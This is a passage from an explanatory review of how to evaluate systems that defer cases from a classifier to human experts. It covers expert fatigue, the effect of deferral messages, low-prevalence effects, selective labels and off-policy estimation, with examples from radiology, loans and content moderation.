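| Every second image | 85% | 85% | 95% |
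| The last 100 | 75% | 75% | 95% |

The replay is accurate if the worker would have tired over time regardless of how many answers they gave. If answering caused the fatigue, all three rules are equally good, but their replay results differ by up to 20 points. They would also leave out any benefit of resting the expert early in order to use them later, as FALCON's rule does.

The error can also go the other way. If a hospital's stored answers come from days with 50 scans and the new system sends each radiologist 150, the replay will use answers from radiologists who were less tired than the live ones will be. More stored answers of the same kind don't help, because when the expert answers every case, elapsed time and the number of cases answered rise together, so their effects can't be separated. A simulator such as Zhang and colleagues' can represent fatigue from workload, but someone has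 to decide beforehand that workload is the cause and how strong its effect is.

Separating the effect of the hour from the effect of the number of cases already answered requires experts who have answered different numbers of cases at the same hour. The Norwegian analysis could adjust for the hour because radiologists start their batches at different times, but they also choose when to start and stop, which could bias the comparison. Assigning workloads at random would remove that problem, but measuring rare errors would require a very large trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity as large as the Norwegian one, a trial would need about 2,400 cancers in each group, or about 520,000 readings per group.

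Measuring one person's drift is even harder. In *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening*, Sechopoulos, Abbey and colleagues (2022) had 21 Dutch radiologists swipe a tablet to record how suspicious each case looked during their normal screening work, which produced 42,215 time-stamped scores, about 2,000 per radiologist. That may be enough to see whether someone's scores shift in the same way in every session. But at the Dutch detection rate of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, each radiologist's cases would include only about 13 cancers, too few to show whether that person misses more late in the day.

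## Experts who answer differently when a case is deferred to them

Deferral can change an expert's answers even when the expert is fresh. The expert may react to learning that a machine deferred the case, which breaks the assumption of indifference to deferral. The expert also sees a different selection of cases than the people who recorded the stored answers did, which breaks the assumption of independence. Researchers have mostly studied the two effects in separate experiments.

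### Telling people that the machine deferred

Bondi and colleagues tested the effect of the message with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to say whether a photograph contained an animal, which is hard when the animal is distant or camouflaged. They recruited 198 participants through the online service Prolific and paid each £7 for 20 to 30 minutes. Participants first learned about the task and the AI model, and practised on ten images with the model's help.

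Each participant then judged 80 images that the model had deferred, 20 with each of four messages. To stop easy images from favouring one message, the researchers used four different random pairings of images and messages.

| Message shown with the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from published averages over pairs of conditions.) Guessing would score 50%. The 3.5-point gain from the deferral message alone is too large to be explained by chance. Bondi and colleagues believe participants concentrated harder because they took the message to mean the image was difficult. They suggest that later studies record response times, which would help test this explanation.

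Answers in the "no message" condition aren't quite equivalent to stored answers, because participants knew that the model could defer. They saw the deferral message on half of the images, but nobody told them that the model had deferred all 80. They may have assumed that an image without the message was easy and looked at it less carefully. If so, part of the 3.5-point difference comes from the missing message making answers worse. The experiment also didn't compare participants with the volunteers whose stored labels Bondi and colleagues had used to choose the deferral rule, so it doesn't measure the gap between replay and live accuracy.

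### Why seeing the prediction lowered accuracy

The harm from showing the model's prediction came from images the model got wrong. Participants who saw only the prediction were right on 41.9% of these images, compared with an average of 50.6% in the other three conditions. On images the model got right, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points compared with no message.

Showing participants the model's prediction raised their agreement with it by 11.6 percentage points where their confidence was low and by 4.5 points where it was high. With no message, they agreed with the model on 69.6% of the images it got right and 44.9% of those it got wrong, so the prediction could change a larger share of answers on the images it got wrong. These figures fit about one in six of the people who would have disagreed with the model switching to its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Showing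 the prediction could therefore do net harm even though participants did not trust wrong predictions more than right ones.

The size of the harm also depends on how often the model is right. Bondi and colleagues chose the 80 images so that the model was right on exactly half, and showing the prediction alone lowered accuracy by about 1.8 points. The full test set had 1,297 deferred images, and the model was right on 57.7% of them. If participants reacted the same way to those images, the loss would be about 0.7 points. Under the same assumption, showing the prediction would help if the model were right on more than 63% of images. This may partly explain why Sun and colleagues found that radiologists benefited greatly from the suggestions of a much more accurate AI model.

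Bondi and colleagues do not expect their specific results to hold for other datasets or for people with more expertise. They gave the same survey to two specialists who worked with the Serengeti images. The deferral message improved both specialists' accuracy, but it interacted slightly differently with the prediction. Two people are too few to show how specialists in general would respond.

### When 3.5 points matter

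At Bondi and colleagues' deferral rate of about 1%, a 3.5-point change in human accuracy would change the system's overall accuracy by 0.035 points, or about 45 images in the test set of roughly 150,000. If a system deferred 30% of its cases, its overall accuracy would change by about one point.

The change looks larger when compared with the benefit of asking people at all. If the 80 images had contained right and wrong predictions in the same proportions as the full set of deferred images, participants without a message would have been right on about 60% of them, only about two points better than the model. Another 3.5 points would almost triple that advantage, so the message could affect whether human review is worthwhile.

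### Announced and hidden deferral

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) found no clear effect from telling people about deferral. Their 196 participants sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as airplane and bear. The deferral system had learned from stored human answers which photographs people were likely to get right. Each participant was in one of three groups and sorted 20 photographs.

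| Group | Photographs | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Belief in own ability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told about deferral | Deferred by the system | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Not told | Deferred by the system | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Working alone | Random | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

The classifier was right on 60% of the deferred photographs and 75.8% of the whole test set. Combining its answers with those of the participants who knew about the deferral gave 80.0% accuracy, higher than either the classifier or the participants achieved alone. These figures imply that the system deferred about 17% of the photographs.

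The deferral groups scored 17 points higher than the people working alone, but they saw different photographs, which the system had picked to suit people. The gap therefore doesn't show that deferral made anyone more accurate on a given photograph. Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to participants' greater belief in their own ability. But they measured that belief after the task, so participants may have felt more able because they had recognised more of the photographs.

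Choosing suitable cases to defer to people is still valuable. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues found that combined performance improved when the AI delegated cases to people, but not when people delegated cases to the AI.

The fair test of the message compares the two groups that received deferred photographs, whose accuracy differed by 0.8 points. With about 65 people in each group, the uncertainty is roughly four points either way, so the study can't rule out an effect as large as the one Bondi and colleagues found. Participants in this study also had less to gain from concentrating harder, because they were already right on most of the photographs.

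### Clinicians who see "the model defers to you"

A deferral message can change the kinds of mistakes professionals make. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. The cases came from real hospital records, slightly altered to protect privacy. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and each condition had its own treatment.

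Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six patients, 125 clinicians saw an AI model's score for all three conditions. The other 134 saw a version that replaced the model's wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you". The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to replace. They also replaced some correct scores, about 11% of the total, because a real system would make mistakes.

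The main results cover conditions where the researchers had marked the model's score as potentially harmful. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the scores. Hiding the scores recovered part of the loss, but clinicians who saw the deferral message failed to treat a condition significantly more often than they did without AI. The increase was clearest among those who had not used AI in their clinical practice. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment for these patients.

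The shift happened even though the clinicians had to tick a box to continue, confirming they understood that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". They may still have taken the lack of a warning as mild reassurance.

Another explanation is that clinicians could see the model's scores for the patient's other conditions. If the model deferred on pneumonia but rated heart failure as likely, a clinician might have treated the heart failure and looked no further. The result may therefore not apply to systems that show the expert only the deferral message. Clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. Even so, replaying the answers clinicians gave without AI would have understated how many conditions they left untreated in this workflow.

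An average can also hide opposite reactions to the same system. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. One version gave advice on every decision, and the other withheld it on some, chosen at random. The quality of the advice was the same, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes withheld it, while those who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less.

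Wolczynski and colleagues link the difference to the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's advice against one's own judgment. Withholding some advice seemed to ease that effort for the self-rated experts. The result concerns decisions where the AI did give advice, so in systems that show experts suggestions on only some cases, deferring one case without a suggestion may change how an expert uses the suggestion on the next.

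### How deferral changes the mix of cases

Deferral changes the mix of cases an expert sees, even if the expert never learns that they were deferred. About 30% of the Serengeti photographs contain an animal, compared with 46% of the deferred ones (603 of 1,297). The difference can be larger when one class is rare. Under one of the rules that Pesenti and colleagues tested on chest X-rays, the rarer class was almost five times as common among the deferred cases as in the whole set.

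People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%. Later experiments found the same effect with mammograms, skin lesions and baggage scans. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible to it.

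People could miss rare targets because they become worse at recognising them or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. *Sensitivity* here means how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the *criterion* is how suspicious something must look before the person reports it. In screening studies, sensitivity instead means the share of cancers found.

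*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a task in which 1–30% of trials contained a target with one in which 40–60% did. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations (plausible range 1.5 to 2.1), but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably either. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be somewhat lower.

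A shift in the experts' criterion can make replay accuracy misleading in an unexpected direction. Suppose a screening programme has 10,000 mammograms, 40 of which show cancer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a similar rate for North America, three or four cancers per 1,000 women. A system defers 1,000 of the scans to radiologists, including 36 of those with cancer, so cancer is nine times as common in the deferred scans as in the full set. The stored answers come from radiologists who read all 10,000.

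Suppose also that healthy scans have an average suspicion score of 0 and scans with cancer have an average of 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. If radiologists report scans above 2.0 when cancer is rare and above 1.5 in the new queue, the expected results for the deferred scans are:

| Answers | Criterion | Cancers missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 2.0 | 11 | 22 | 96.7% |
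| Live | 1.5 | 6 | 64 | 93.0% |

The live radiologists find five more cancers, but their accuracy is 3.7 points lower than in the replay. Their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue is the same in both rows. The size of the criterion shift is invented, and the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined don't show how large it would be between 0.4% and 3.6%.

The error reverses if the stored answers come from a collection in which half the cases are targets. Readers would have used a looser criterion there than on a live queue with few targets, so the replay would understate how many targets they miss on the live queue. If the miss rates from Wolfe and colleagues' experiment applied to the 36 cancers, the replay would show about three misses, while live radiologists would miss about 11.

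The size of the shift also depends on what feedback the expert gets. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, which probably encourages people to keep giving that answer. A radiologist may wait weeks for a result, so laboratory studies with immediate feedback may overstate the effect in a clinic.

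Some tasks without feedback produce the opposite shift. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which people sorted items that varied along a continuous scale. When one category became rarer, people began to put items in it that they would previously have left out. A content moderator whose queue contains fewer abusive posts might start to classify milder posts as abusive.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. If they are right, a queue where targets are more common could help experts stay attentive, in addition to any effect of telling them a case is difficult.

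The effect of rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to remove it, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested adding catch trials to breast screening and found that this did not detect more cancers than having two people read each scan.

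### Would hiding the deferral restore the stored answers?

If a deferral message changes how experts answer, the designers could leave it out. Experts would then treat a deferred case like any other, and their stored answers would again predict their live ones well. Hemmer and colleagues' results give this proposal some support, because participants who didn't know about the deferral performed about as well as those who knew.

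Hiding the message does not change the mix of deferred cases. In the mammogram example, the radiologists would still see cancer in 3.6% of scans rather than the original 0.4%. To restore the original rate, the hospital would have to add 8,000 healthy scans to the 1,000 deferred ones. The radiologists would then read 9,000 of the 10,000 scans, which would defeat the purpose of deferring.

The workload also changes even if experts don't know why, so the number or difficulty of the cases may still tire them. They are still responsible for the result, unlike people who only label research data. Bondi, Hemmer, Jabbour and their colleagues did not vary what depended on the answers, so their experiments can't show how much this responsibility affects them.

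Experts may also realize that a system is deferring cases to them, even if nobody tells them. Hemmer and colleagues' participants sorted 20 photographs in about ten minutes and had no reason to suspect that a system had chosen the photographs. Hospital staff would usually know that a deferral system was in use, and a long run of difficult scans would be a sign that the system had deferred them. Hiding the deferral may also make experts less accurate. In the Serengeti experiment, people were most accurate when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction.

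Hemmer and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of cases can affect people who don't know about it. The group that was unaware of the deferral reported more satisfaction and more belief in their own ability than the group given random photographs. The published averages don't show whether this also changed how they answered a given photograph.

The original data could provide a first test of how the mix of photographs affects people's answers without any message. The people who worked alone received random photographs from the whole test set, so about 17% of their answers, or roughly 220, should be for photographs that the system would have deferred. The test would compare these with the unaware group's answers to the same photographs, but with so few answers it could detect only a difference of more than about five points.

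## What recorded decisions can reveal about a deferral rule

A running deferral system logs its own decisions. The expert answers in this log were given live, so unlike answers collected beforehand, they reflect any reaction to the system's messages, workload and mix of cases. But the expert has answered only the cases that the system deferred. To find out whether deferral helped, or whether another rule would do better, evaluators have to estimate what would have happened to the same cases under a different decision.

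### Two potential outcomes for each case

Palomba and colleagues treat this as a problem of cause and effect. For case $i$, let $T_i(0)$ be 1 if the classifier's answer would be right and 0 if it would be wrong, and let $T_i(1)$ be the same for the expert. The effect of deferring the case is

$$\tau_i=T_i(1)-T_i(0).$$

The effect of deferring a case on correctness is +1 if only the expert would be right, −1 if only the classifier would be right, and 0 if both would be right or both would be wrong.

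Most deferral rules defer every case whose deferral score is at or above a cutoff. Economists and medical researchers often study treatments assigned this way, such as a scholarship for everyone above a certain exam mark, and call the score the *running variable*. How much a log can reveal depends on whether the classifier's answers to the deferred cases are available.

### When the classifier's answers are known for every case

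Suppose an online platform lets a classifier moderate most posts and defers a few to people. Its developers can also run the classifier on the deferred posts without acting on the results. They then have both potential outcomes for every deferred post, which a drug trial can almost never provide for a patient.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the system deferred 200, of which the expert got 160 right and the classifier would have got 120 right. The 200 cases might break down as follows:

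| Expert | Classifier | Cases | Effect of deferring each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | +1 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |

The average effect on the deferred cases is (60 − 20) / 200, or 20 percentage points. An auditor who knows only the two overall accuracies and the share of cases deferred can calculate this figure by dividing the system's four-point gain by that share, 0.20.

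As with the fraud analysts' file, the log can't show the effect of deferring any of the other 800 cases. The classifier got 40 of them wrong, and the expert might have corrected all 40 or none. The 20-point effect can't be extrapolated to these cases, because the rule left the classifier the cases that looked better suited to it.

Palomba and colleagues calculated such effects for seven deferral systems on five datasets, using stored human answers for four and a simulated expert for the fifth. The table gives the results for the most accurate system on each dataset at 80% coverage.

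| Dataset | Classifier alone | Whole system | Average effect on deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 68.9% | 77.1% | +39.6 points |
| CIFAR-10H (photographs) | 93.9% | 97.8% | +20.0 points |
| Galaxy Zoo (galaxy images) | 84.3% | 85.6% | +6.8 points |
| Hate speech (tweets) | 87.8% | 92.3% | +23.2 points |
| Chest X-rays | 83.2% | 87.0% | +20.9 points |

Only the Galaxy Zoo effect could plausibly be due to chance after a strict correction for the number of tests. The human annotators were right on 74.3% of the galaxy images, so deferring most images lowered accuracy. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral would not improve on full automation there. At 80% coverage, the estimated effect is positive but far from significant under the strict correction. This is weak evidence that deferring 20% of the images helps, but it doesn't show that doing so would be useless.

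A system can show a large average effect while deferring the wrong number of cases. On CIFAR-10H, the effect was 27.7 points when the system deferred about 10% of images and 20.0 points when it deferred about 20%. But the whole system was less accurate at the lower rate, at 96.5% compared with 97.8%, because it left more of the classifier's mistakes uncorrected. Palomba and colleagues suggest that a team could choose the coverage that gives the largest average effect. That would favour deferring only a few cases on which the expert has a very large advantage.

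The same calculation also works for separate groups of people. On the chest X-rays at 80% coverage, deferral raised accuracy by 26.2 points for men and 14.5 points for women. Only the men's figure passed the strict threshold, and Palomba and colleagues infer that deferral benefits male patients but not female ones. Their published significance levels imply a standard error of about five points for each figure, so the 12-point difference between the groups could be due to chance. The result justifies collecting more data on female patients but doesn't prove that they gain nothing.

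### When each case has only one answer

Sometimes an evaluator can't obtain the classifier's answers to deferred cases. Running the model may be expensive, or its owner may refuse to show an outside auditor any answers that the system didn't use. A hospital has a similar problem when it hands some of its doctors' cases to a classifier and wants to know the effect of that change, because the doctors no longer answer those cases.

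Comparing the classifier's accuracy on the cases it keeps with the expert's accuracy on the cases it defers would be misleading. In the 1,000-case example, the classifier was right on 95% of the cases it kept, and the expert was right on 80% of the deferred cases, which were harder. The expert therefore looks 15 points worse, even though deferral raised accuracy on those cases by 20 points.

*Regression discontinuity* avoids most of this problem by comparing cases just below the cutoff with cases just above it. If the cutoff is a score of 0.60, a case at 0.599 should be much like one at 0.601, except that the classifier answers the first and the expert the second. Suppose the system has been running for long enough to record these results:

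| Deferral score | Who answered | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.55 | Classifier | 80% |
| 0.55–0.60 | Classifier | 76% |
| 0.60–0.65 | Expert | 83% |
| 0.65–0.70 | Expert | 82% |

The classifier's accuracy falls by four points per band, so extending the trend by half a band gives 74% at the cutoff. The expert's accuracy falls by one point per band, which gives 83.5% at the cutoff. Deferring a case at the cutoff would therefore raise accuracy by an estimated 9.5 points, and moving such a case from the expert to the classifier would lower it by the same amount.

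The estimate applies only at the cutoff. At higher scores, the classifier may do much worse and deferral may help much more, but the log has no classifier answers for those cases. A positive effect at the cutoff indicates that the system should defer slightly more, if the expert has time, and a negative effect indicates that it should defer slightly less. The effect should be about zero at the cutoff that gives the highest accuracy. If similar experts work with the same classifier at two sites with different cutoffs, evaluators can also estimate the effect for scores between the two cutoffs, as long as the classifier's accuracy varies with the score in a similar way at both sites.

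The method assumes *continuity*, meaning that each party's expected accuracy would change smoothly with the score if that party answered all the cases around the cutoff. Continuity can fail if people influence the score. For example, staff who know the cutoff might edit a referral form to get a worrying case to a radiologist. Cases just above the cutoff would then differ from those just below it in ways other than who answers them.

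Palomba and colleagues add that continuity could fail if experts put extra effort into deferred cases, as some people do when they learn that a machine has deferred to them. This extra effort is part of the effect if the hospital wants to measure deferral as its experts experience it, but it makes the estimate too favourable to the expert if the hospital wants to compare the classifier with an expert who reads every scan as routine work.

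Evaluators can't prove continuity from the log, because each side of the cutoff lacks one party's answers. They can look for signs that it fails, such as a jump at the cutoff in the number of cases or in a feature that deferral can't affect, like the patient's age. They can also repeat the analysis at false cutoffs, where the same party decides on both sides and the estimated effect should normally be close to zero.

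The method worked as expected on the synthetic data. For the most accurate system, the estimated effect changed from −34.5 points at 40% coverage to +28.8 points at 50%, and accuracy peaked at 40%. On the four real datasets, most estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The Galaxy Zoo results also failed several checks because the scores bunched around a single value and accuracy could change abruptly with a tiny change in score.

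Much of the uncertainty comes from small samples. In the worked example, the 9.5-point estimate has a standard error of about two points with 2,000 cases in each band, but about 20 points with only 20 cases in each. The X-ray test set had fewer than 900 images, so few could lie near any one cutoff.

### Weighting the results of random deferral

To evaluate a very different rule from a log, evaluators need the current system to have made some of its decisions at random. Random deferral can also help a system learn as it runs, but here its use is to provide results for decisions that the current rule would rarely make. If $\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the current system takes action $a$ on a case with features $x$, and $\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)$ is the same probability under the new rule, the estimated value of the new rule is

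$$\hat V_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the action that the system took on case $i$ and $r_i$ is its result, such as 1 for a right answer. This is *inverse-probability weighting*, which applies to whole decisions the correction used earlier for bought expert answers. A result counts for more if the old system was unlikely to produce it, and for nothing if the new rule would never take that action.

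Suppose a platform has 500 sarcastic posts and 500 that quote someone else's insults. Its current system defers 10% of the sarcastic posts and 90% of the quotations, chosen at random within each type. The proposed rule would do the opposite, deferring every sarcastic post and no quotations. On average, the log would contain these results:

| Type of post | Who decided | Posts | Right | Weight | Weighted right answers |
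|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | Moderator | 50 | 45 | 10 | 450 |
| Sarcastic | Classifier | 450 | 315 | 0 | 0 |
| Quotation | Moderator | 450 | 378 | 0 | 0 |
| Quotation | Classifier | 50 | 40 | 10 | 400 |

The current system is right on 778 of the 1,000 posts, or 77.8%. The weighted total for the new rule is 850, or 85%, although the platform has never used that rule.

The estimate is correct on average but very noisy, because it relies on only 100 of the 1,000 posts. Its standard error is almost nine points, more than the estimated gain. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of posts, a common remedy, reduces the standard error to about 3.6 points. Using the new rule on 1,000 posts would give a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the log would need about ten times as many posts to match that precision.

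The weights work only if the old system had some chance of taking every action the new rule would take, a condition called *overlap*. If the current system never deferred sarcastic posts, the 450 weighted right answers in the first row would disappear, and the formula would put the new rule's accuracy at 40%. More data of the same kind would not correct this. An ordinary cutoff has no overlap, because it always defers on one side and never on the other. Deferring people's cases at random would create overlap, but Palomba and colleagues consider that impractical and unethical, which is partly why they turned to regression discontinuity.

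Evaluators also need to know the probability that each case was assigned to each decision-maker. A program that assigns cases at random can record these probabilities exactly. When a supervisor assigns the cases, evaluators have to estimate the probabilities from recorded features, and the result will be biased if the supervisor also used unrecorded information that affects who would be right.

### When the decision determines whether anyone learns the truth

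All these calculations require knowing whether each answer was right. In many jobs, the decision determines whether anyone can find out. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it gives them a loan, and a court learns whether defendants would reoffend before trial only if a judge releases them. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only for calls that a worker selects for investigation. Researchers call these outcomes *selective labels*.

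Medicine has long had a version of the problem, known as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that doctors order a definitive test for only some patients, so evaluating a diagnostic model only on those patients can misrepresent how it would perform on everyone. Training has the same weakness. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on the observed outcomes estimates the chance of an outcome among the people a human chose to accept, not among all applicants.

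Selective labels make disagreements in one direction harder to judge than disagreements in the other. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a company that wanted to automate small loans. When a loan officer had approved an application that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which decision was right. There was no such record for applications the officer had refused but the model would have approved, because no loan was made. When the officer and the model agreed, a missing outcome didn't affect the comparison, because they were either both right or both wrong.

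Suppose officers handle 1,000 applications. They approve 50 that the model would refuse, and 20 of these borrowers default, so the model would have made 10 fewer correct decisions than the officers on this group. The officers also refuse 100 applicants whom the model would approve. Here the model would have made 100 more correct decisions than the officers if all the applicants would have repaid, and 100 fewer if all would have defaulted. Overall, the model could therefore be anywhere from 11 percentage points less accurate than the officers to 9 percentage points more accurate.

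Narrowing this range requires further assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single figure by making two. It assumes that the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones among people with the same recorded features, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. As with missing expert answers, the first assumption fails if officers relied on something they didn't record.

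A randomised comparison can avoid the difficulty when people make the final decision throughout. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, consider a design in which decision-makers receive an AI recommendation on a random selection of cases. Suppose each half of such a trial has 1,000 loan applications. Without the AI, officers approve 700, of whom 70 default. With it, they approve 720, of whom 60 default. Let $B$ be the number of applicants in each half who would default if given a loan, which should be the same on average because of the random assignment. The right decisions are the loans that borrowers repay plus the refusals of people who would have defaulted:

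$$\text{without AI: } 630+(B-70)=560+B,\qquad \text{with AI: } 660+(B-60)=600+B.$$

The unknown $B$ cancels, so the AI's advice leads to 40 more right decisions per 1,000 applications. A lender could use the same subtraction to compare two deferral rules if it assigned applicants to them at random.

### Learning to defer from past choices

The deferral methods described so far assume that every row of the training table has a true label. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) starts instead from a log of what people did and how each decision turned out. For example, an airline may know whether a delayed passenger who received a voucher flew with it again, but not whether a refund would have worked better.

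Their method learns two things, a policy $\pi$ that chooses actions and a router that gives each case a probability $d(x)$ of going to a person. Training maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[d(x_i)\,(r_i-C)+\big(1-d(x_i)\big)\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i\right],$$

where $C$ is the cost of a person's time and $\hat\pi_0$ is the estimated probability that people chose the recorded action. The human term needs no weights because people made all the decisions in the log. The other term weights the same results to estimate how well the algorithm would have done.

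Suppose agents gave vouchers to 80 of 100 similar passengers and refunds to the other 20. If 40 of those given vouchers and 14 of those given refunds returned, the agents' success rate was 54%. An algorithm that always gives refunds has an estimated success rate of 70%, because only one in five passengers got a refund and each of the 14 who returned is therefore counted five times. The router should therefore leave such passengers to the algorithm, even before counting the cost of an agent's time.

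Overlap fails if agents never give refunds to a certain kind of passenger. Gao and colleagues suggest assuming in such cases that the option experts never choose is the worse one. They found some support for this in CIFAR-10H. On 4,308 images where the workers' choice was almost perfectly predictable, the average reward was 0.9995 out of 1. On 2,000 test images, the people earned a total reward of 1,790, the jointly trained human-AI system 1,831, and the same system with the added assumption 1,858.

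Experts can also be consistently wrong. If loan officers always refuse people from one neighbourhood, every refusal counts as correct under the assumption, and the log contains no repayments from those people that could prove a refusal wrong. Gao and colleagues prove that the resulting bias is no larger than the loss from the experts' consistent mistakes, but the people refused would still suffer the full effect of those mistakes. The assumption is safer for photographs than for loans, because CIFAR-10 supplies independent labels to check it against.

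Gao and colleagues built the logs for the experiments from labelled datasets by hiding the results of actions nobody took. They point out that a log from a running deferral system would need more careful weighting, because people and the algorithm would have handled different kinds of cases. If the system had deferred a case with probability 0.1 and the expert chose the recorded action with probability 0.2, that result could need a weight of 1/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50.

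### When a new rule changes the expert's work

Even perfect randomisation of individual cases doesn't guarantee Palomba and colleagues' assumption of no interference between cases.

The radiologist in the earlier example is right on 90% of the first 100 scans she receives in a day and 60% of the next 100. Her hospital has 200 similar scans a day. Its classifier is right on 85% of them, and its system defers a random half to her. The log shows that she is right on 90 of her 100 scans. To estimate the accuracy of a rule that defers every scan, each logged scan is given a weight of two, because only half were deferred, and the result is 90%. Under that rule she would actually receive all 200 scans and be right on 75%, which is worse than leaving them all to the classifier. The estimate is too high because her accuracy falls when her workload doubles. The same method would work for a rule that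 changed which scans she received but still sent her 100 a day.

Interference also means that deferring more cases can lower overall accuracy even when the regression discontinuity estimate is positive. Suppose the expert is five percentage points more accurate than the classifier at the cutoff, but each additional case lowers her accuracy on the day's other 100 cases by a tenth of a point. Deferring one more case then gains an average of 0.05 correct answers on that case and loses 0.1 on the others, for a net loss of 0.05.

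The assumption is easier to defend for loans than for expert answers. D'Amour explains that Ben-Michael and colleagues' method requires repayment to depend only on whether the applicant received a loan, not on how the lender decided or which other applicants it approved. Borrowers usually know little about the lender's other decisions, but an expert works through the whole queue and may change her standards when the mix of cases changes, which could affect whether she answers correctly.

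A new rule can change the incoming cases as well. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decision-makers whose published model changes the population they later assess and determines which outcomes they see. For instance, fraudsters who learn that a shop reviews large gift card purchases may switch to small ones, and the old log would then have few examples of the new fraud.

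A hospital can check for interference from workload by comparing the radiologist's accuracy on randomly deferred scans on busy and quiet days. But if its system defers each of 200 daily scans with a probability of one half, she will receive between 86 and 114 scans on about 95% of days, so the log will contain almost no days with 150 or 200. To learn about those, the hospital would have to randomise whole days to lighter or heavier deferral. The precision of the comparison would then depend on the number of days rather than the number of scans, so a precise answer would take much longer to get.

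## From retrospective simulation to live use in breast screening

Researchers first simulated one company's deferral system on mammograms that radiologists had already read. German screening centres then used a later version on patients. Two studies from the English breast screening programme provide evidence on another company's system.

In both programmes, two people read each mammogram. Depending on local rules, a disagreement or any suspicion sends the case to a panel of readers, who decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. German centres call this a consensus conference and English ones call it arbitration.

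### The simulation on stored readings

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a system from the Berlin company Vara that scores each examination for how suspicious it looks. The system clears examinations below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and refers the rest to a radiologist.

For the referred examinations, the replay used the radiologist's original decision, made in routine screening without AI and before any consensus conference. The main test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two sites that had supplied no training data. Leibig and colleagues weighted the cases to match the proportions in real screening.

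| Who decides | Sensitivity (cancers flagged) | Specificity (healthy women cleared) |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI when confident, radiologist otherwise | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI alone was worse than the radiologist on both measures, but the two combined were better than either alone, a result called complementarity. Before rounding, the combination improved on the radiologist by 2.6 percentage points in sensitivity and 1.0 in specificity. The AI cleared 63.0% of examinations. Vara funded the study, employed several of its authors and helped prepare the manuscript, but the authors from outside the company controlled the data and the decision to publish.

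The replay treats the AI's confident decisions as final, as if no radiologist saw those examinations. Leibig and colleagues assumed this to avoid modelling how radiologists react to an AI's output. In the product they planned, a radiologist would see a prefilled normal report for each examination the AI cleared, and would be warned about a flagged examination only after judging it normal. Live accuracy could therefore be higher than simulated accuracy if radiologists corrected the AI's mistakes, or lower if they rejected its correct warnings.

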